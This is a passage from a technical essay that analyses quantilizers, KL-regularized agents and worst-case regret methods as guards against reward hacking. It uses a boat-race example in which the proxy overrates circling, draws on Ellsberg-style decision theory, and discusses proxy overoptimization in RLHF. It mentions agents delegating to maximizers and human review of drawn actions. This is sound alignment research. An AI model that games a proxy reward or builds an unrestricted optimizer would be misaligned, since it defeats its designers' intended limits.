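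The loss of protection also weakens a traditional argument for quantilizers. An agent that aims only for a good-enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't do this if γ makes delegating to a maximizer very unlikely. That holds at q = 0.1, but at the quantile needed for the one-in-a-billion task, a quantilizer could delegate half the time even if γ does so only once in a billion draws.

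Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly predicts that making agents optimize less strongly won't be a cost-effective safety measure, because the restriction applies to all of an agent's planning and execution. Cohen and colleagues also accept that KL regularization may limit what superhuman AI can do, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

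Defenders can reply that many useful tasks are more like the table's first row. For harder tasks, designers could take γ from specialists instead of ordinary people. If specialists succeed once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.002 succeeds half the time, and 150,000 catastrophe-free samples are enough. But designers would have to collect those samples from specialists, whose mistakes may be more dangerous than novices'.

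Another reply is to divide the task into steps. If a project has nine steps and γ gets each one right a tenth of the time, γ completes the project about once in a billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 could complete it every time, if the proxy scores good steps above bad ones. But this makes the completed project a billion times more likely than it is under γ, so quantilizing each step gives no useful protection against harm that comes from the combination of steps, as in Taylor's example of the share-trading AI.

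## Is worst-case reasoning the right rule here?

Even if γ is safe and matches the behaviour its designers intended, and they have measured the proxy's average error under γ, they still need a reason to pick the policy with the best worst case. The derivations of the quantilizer and the KL-regularized agent assume that rule without justifying it.

### Almost every policy has an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that any policy that is robust to a set of reward functions is also optimal for some entropy-regularized reward. They take a maxmin policy p* for the set and define the reward of each action as ln p*(a), so an agent that maximizes this reward plus entropy reproduces p*. They concede that designers still have to solve the robust problem to find this reward.

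The same construction works with a base distribution. Any policy p that gives some probability to every action in γ is the KL-regularized optimum for the score λ·ln(p/γ). For example, a boat-race policy might run aground 90% of the time, finish 5% of the time and circle 5% of the time. At λ = 1, this policy is optimal if running aground scores 0.59, finishing scores −2.08 and circling scores −0.69. It is therefore also the best reply to the KL adversary, but that is no reason to think that running aground is prudent.

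Even with U and γ fixed, designers have a lot of freedom because they choose the penalty. If a policy's density ratio rises steadily with U, some convex penalty on the ratio makes that policy optimal, and duality lets us interpret that penalty as an adversary. For example, people use best-of-10 sampling without an adversary in mind, yet in the running example it is the best reply to one who can put any non-negative cost c on each action but has the average of c¹⁰ under γ subtracted from its payoff.

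A single policy can also have many adversaries because, as Brekelmans and colleagues stress, its worst-case errors depend on which divergence the penalty uses and how strong the penalty is. The table shows the cost that four adversaries would put on each action in the boat race against the KL-regularized agent's policy from the first example (aground 21.5%, finish 46.7%, circle 31.8%).

| Adversary | Run aground | Finish | Circle |
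|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 1 | −0.84 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence, coefficient 1 | −0.89 | −0.16 | 1.85 |
| Fixed allowance, k = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Depending on the adversary, the proxy overrates finishing the race, underrates it or values it correctly. We can't tell from the policy which of these errors its designers fear. Similarly, Strzalecki's multiplier agent can make the same choices as an agent that trusts its model and dislikes risk.

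Designers therefore need to justify the ambiguity set independently of the policy. Taylor's derivation allows this because it starts from a limit on the average hidden cost, which people can check by judging actions drawn from γ, and then derives q from that limit. Developers who start with a KL penalty and then work out its adversary learn which condition they would have to check, E_γ[e^{c/λ}] ≤ 1, but not whether it holds.

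Eysenbach and Levine also test a method that starts from a set of reward functions and searches for a reward whose entropy-regularized policy has a guarantee under all of them. In each of ten problems, the agent has five actions and the set contains five randomly drawn reward functions. The resulting policies reach 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average, compared with 56% for assuming the lowest of the five rewards for every action and 60% for choosing uniformly at random. Eysenbach and Levine expected the method to fall somewhat short of the best possible, because it protects against many more reward functions than the original five.

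### When the adversary moves

Randomizing protects the agent only from an opponent who must move without seeing which action was drawn. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the value of randomness with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. A player who picks at random breaks even on average against an opponent who knows the probabilities, but loses every time to one who sees the hand before choosing.

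The table shows how timing changes the guarantees in the boat race with k = 0.2.

| Policy | Adversary sees only the probabilities | Adversary sees the action drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always circle | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An adversary who sees the draw puts a cost of 2 on circling if circling is drawn, or 0.5 on finishing if finishing is drawn, so the agent does best by always finishing. If γ is spread over a continuous range of actions, this adversary can put an unlimited cost on the action drawn, and no policy has any guarantee, not even copying γ.

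The same issue arose in the first replies to Ellsberg. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa asked what people with the usual preferences (red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow") should think of two packages, each settled by a fair coin:

- **Package A:** bet on red if the coin lands heads, and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails.
- **Package B:** bet on black if the coin lands heads, and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

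Package A gives these people the bet they prefer whichever way the coin lands, so they should prefer it. But whatever the colour of the ball, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance at the prize. Raiffa took this as a reason to give up the usual preferences.

A maxmin chooser can answer that the argument mixes up two orders of events. If nature fixes the urn before the coin lands, both packages have a worst-case chance of 1/2, and the chooser is indifferent. If nature can pick the worst urn after the coin lands, package A still has a chance of 1/2, but package B has only 1/6, the average of 0 and 1/3.

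Later economists built the timing into their theories. In Kota Saito's model, a weight between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the chooser believes randomizing protects against ambiguity. With the guarantees in the table above, the quantilizer beats always finishing when the weight is above 1/4. In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's model, nature settles part of the uncertainty before the draw and part after it, and randomizing hedges only against the first part.

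Randomizing helps when the cost function is fixed before the agent draws an action, as it is with a faulty proxy. The game score overrates circling by 2 whichever action the agent draws. The quantilizer's average true utility is therefore at least 0.8 for any cost function within the limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same assumption about language models, since developers must commit to one policy before they know which preferences it will face. The assumption fails if somebody can respond to the particular action, such as a trader who sees an order before quoting a price, or an attacker who can predict the agent's pseudo-random numbers.

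The guarantee of 0.8 is also an average over draws, and designers may not want to keep a draw once they see it. Suppose the quantilizer draws "circle". The worst case for circling is 0 and the worst case for finishing is 0.5, so under the maxmin rule they would now override the draw. If they always do this, the agent always finishes and the guarantee falls to 0.5. To keep the 0.8, they must commit in advance to accepting the draw, even though seeing it teaches them nothing about the costs.

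Designers with a single probability distribution over cost functions don't face this problem and never need to randomize. Their expected payoff is E_p[U − c̄], where c̄(a) is the expected cost of action a. This payoff is linear in the action probabilities, so some fixed action is at least as good as any mixture. Even designers who were sure of the adversary's best cost function, which makes circling and finishing both worth 0.8, would be satisfied with an agent that always circles. Eysenbach and Levine note that, in general, a maxmin policy is also optimal for some fixed weighted average of the possible rewards. It may be one of many optimal policies, so they use the entropy term to single it out.

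Randomizing can help an agent with a single prior if the agent has to keep trying and can't remember its earlier attempts. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars, with a 90% chance that it is in the left one. An agent that always looks left has a 10% chance of never finding it. They prove that the expected number of attempts is lowest when the agent chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means looking left 75% of the time. This takes 1.6 attempts on average, compared with 2 for an agent that looks left 90% of the time. An agent with a memory would look left and then right, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

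An entropy-regularized agent follows the square-root rule if its reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the jar's probability. But this justification for randomness assumes that failed attempts are harmless and easy to recognize, whereas hidden costs are harmful and hard to recognize.

### Worst case or average case

*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes nature, the opponent in a maxmin model, as a way to express the chooser's attitude to uncertainty. The order of moves in the game may fit a faulty proxy, but that doesn't show that the attitude is reasonable.

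Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls worst-case methods "appealing shortcut approximations, not improvements on" decision-making based on Savage's axioms. On this view, designers should assign probabilities to the possible cost functions and maximize expected true utility. A worst-case rule is useful only if it gets them close to the same decision with less work.

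Sims also complains that economists who use these methods don't always separate how people should decide from how they do decide. For example, Schneider (2010), in *Multiple Priors Preferences and Financial Markets*, notes that a maxmin model can accommodate Ellsberg's results. That is a good reason to use the model to study investors, but not a reason to build an agent that follows it.

People's randomizing is weak evidence for the same reason. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always chose each option in proportion to its odds of paying off, while rats almost always chose the better option. If one option pays off 70% of the time and the other the remaining 30%, matching wins 58% of the time and always choosing the better option wins 70%.

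Worst-case reasoning can sacrifice expected utility, as the running example shows. Suppose designers know that the average hidden cost under γ is 0.005. They think it 90% likely that every action has the same cost, and 10% likely that the whole cost falls on the top hundredth of scores, at 0.5 per action. The expected cost is then 0.0545 in the top hundredth and 0.0045 elsewhere. The designers do best by always taking an action that scores just under 0.99, which gives an expected true utility of about 0.986, compared with 0.94 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

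The fixed action has no protection if the designers' list of possibilities is incomplete. If the whole cost is on the actions that score between 0.989 and 0.99, each has a cost of 5, and the fixed action is worth about −4. The quantilizer takes an action in that band once in a hundred draws and still averages 0.90. The designers gave this case a probability of zero, so calculating more carefully would not have helped them.

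Economists who use worst-case reasoning appeal to this kind of ignorance. Hansen and Sargent's *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001) studies decision-makers who recognize that their models are approximations. A probability distribution over a list of models can't represent the suspicion that the right model isn't on the list. This argument answers Sims best when designers can put a limit on the size of the proxy's error but can't say where it might lie. If they can describe the likely errors, the single prior uses information that Taylor's limit discards.

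#### Refusing free information

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein objected that if ambiguity aversion is rational, so is some behaviour that most economists find absurd, such as paying to avoid information. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a maxmin chooser who must pick between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" takes "black or yellow", whose worst-case chance of winning is 2/3.

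Now suppose the chooser will first be told whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. When the chooser updates every distribution in the set, the worst-case chance is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the chooser switches to red. Before the announcement, this plan is the same as betting on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of only 1/3. The chooser would therefore give up as much as a 1/3 chance of winning the prize to avoid hearing the announcement.

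Marciano Siniscalchi replied that people who know that some news would change their minds may reasonably avoid it, giving up information to stay committed to their plan. Designers who decline to look at a quantilizer's draw are in the same position. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler gave a different defense of ambiguity aversion, arguing that any particular prior is arbitrary without information and that admitting this is more rational than pretending to have a prior.

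Siniscalchi's reply makes the behaviour understandable, but the behaviour still matters for safety, because designers would normally want people to review an agent's actions before it carries them out. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds if the review uses real evidence about an action's cost and rejects only actions that are worse than their replacements, but not if the review applies the maxmin rule again to each draw.

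Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment by misapplying a habit. In ordinary life, people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds because somebody may have manipulated the odds, but nobody has rigged Ellsberg's urn. The habit suits a faulty proxy better, because an agent that searches for high scores also finds the actions whose scores are too high. This tilts the odds against the designers although nobody intends it. A designer with a single prior can allow for this by expecting larger costs at higher scores, but that requires estimating those costs for actions that γ rarely takes.

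Worst-case reasoning doesn't always lead to restraint. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) reviews criticisms of worst-case policy and argues against the common view that it always makes policymakers respond more aggressively to news. The effect depends on what the policymaker is uncertain about. For soft optimizers, a limit on the average cost under γ pushes the agent back towards γ, while the Wasserstein paper's limit, which ignores γ, pushes it towards choosing uniformly among all responses.

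### Narrowing the adversary

Taylor's adversary can choose any non-negative cost function within the limit, including ones that no person or program could describe. One proposal is to allow only cost functions that a model of limited size can learn. This would also make quantilizing more practical. Sampling works when q is large, but at q = 0.000001 the agent needs a million draws for each action. Designers could instead train a policy and a cost model against each other, with the cost model trained to find a cost that is small on average under γ and large under the policy. Apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations without a known reward, already uses similar methods.

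Another version needs no cost model. A second program sees an action and may bet that it came from the agent rather than γ. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1/q. If the two sources are equally likely, betting on actions in a group is profitable only when the group is more than 1/q times as likely under the agent as under γ. An agent trained to leave no profitable bets therefore satisfies Taylor's cap, at least for every group of actions the second program can recognize.

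Restricting the adversary raises the guarantee, and it can remove the reason to randomize. Suppose that in the running example the cost must be the same for all actions within each tenth of γ, ranked by score. With k = 0.005, the adversary can put a cost of at most 0.05 on the top tenth. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is then guaranteed 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the 0.1-quantilizer against the unrestricted adversary. But if the true cost is 5 on the top thousandth and zero elsewhere, this agent gets −4, while the quantilizer still gets at least 0.90.

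The restriction is therefore safe only if the cost model can learn the proxy's real errors. The maxmin policy with known features had the same weakness, because its worst-case performance fell when the adversary could use features missing from the policy's list. Rare catastrophes are the hardest errors to learn, since a cost model trained on samples from γ has few or no examples of them. Learnable costs may still be sensible for common errors, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers, where the unrestricted adversary makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

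### Worst-case regret

A different remedy for excessive caution keeps the adversary and changes what the agent tries to protect. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares its regret rule with one that protects the agent's worst-case *value*. The adversary is the same for both and may change the scores by a total of δ, in either direction. The value rule maximizes

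E_p[U] − δ·max_a p(a),

because the adversary lowers the score of whichever response the agent gives most often. The regret rule maximizes

E_p[U] − max_a (U(a) − δ·p(a)).

Under the regret rule, the adversary raises the score of a response that already scores well but that the agent rarely gives, so that the agent misses out on it. How the agent hedges under this rule depends on which responses the proxy ranks highest, but the penalty in the value rule does not.

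The paper proves that, for the same δ, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong. But in reward hacking the ranking itself is wrong. In the boat race, for example, the proxy ranks circling above finishing. The table shows both rules with δ = 2.

| | Value rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
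| Chance of finishing | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of circling | 50% | 75% |
| Average reward if the proxy is right | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average reward with the actual hidden cost | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The regret rule leads to more circling because it protects against the possibility that circling is even better than it looks. It is the better rule for designers who mainly fear missing an improvement, but the worse one for those who fear that the top-scoring actions are bad.

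Under Taylor's limit on the cost, maximin and minimax regret both select the 0.1-quantilizer in the running example. Costs there are never negative, and whatever the agent does, the adversary can leave some action that scores almost 1 free of cost. The best choice in hindsight is therefore worth about 1, and the agent's worst-case regret is 1 minus its guarantee. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90, so its worst-case regret is 0.10.

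The paper's experiments favour regret, but other parts of the method contributed to the result. The best version also smooths the adversary's choice over several responses and lets δ grow with the KL divergence. A version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response reached a peak gold score of 1.17, below that of ordinary GRPO. The stronger reward model used for evaluation was also used in choosing the settings.

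A KL penalty doesn't repair the proxy, as the paper objects, but the regret method doesn't either. Its bonus depends only on the proxy's own scores and the policy's probabilities, so it adds no new evidence about which responses the proxy overrates. At the method's peak, its proxy score had risen by 2.53, which is 1.10 more than its gold score had. The gap for PPO at its own peak was 1.15.
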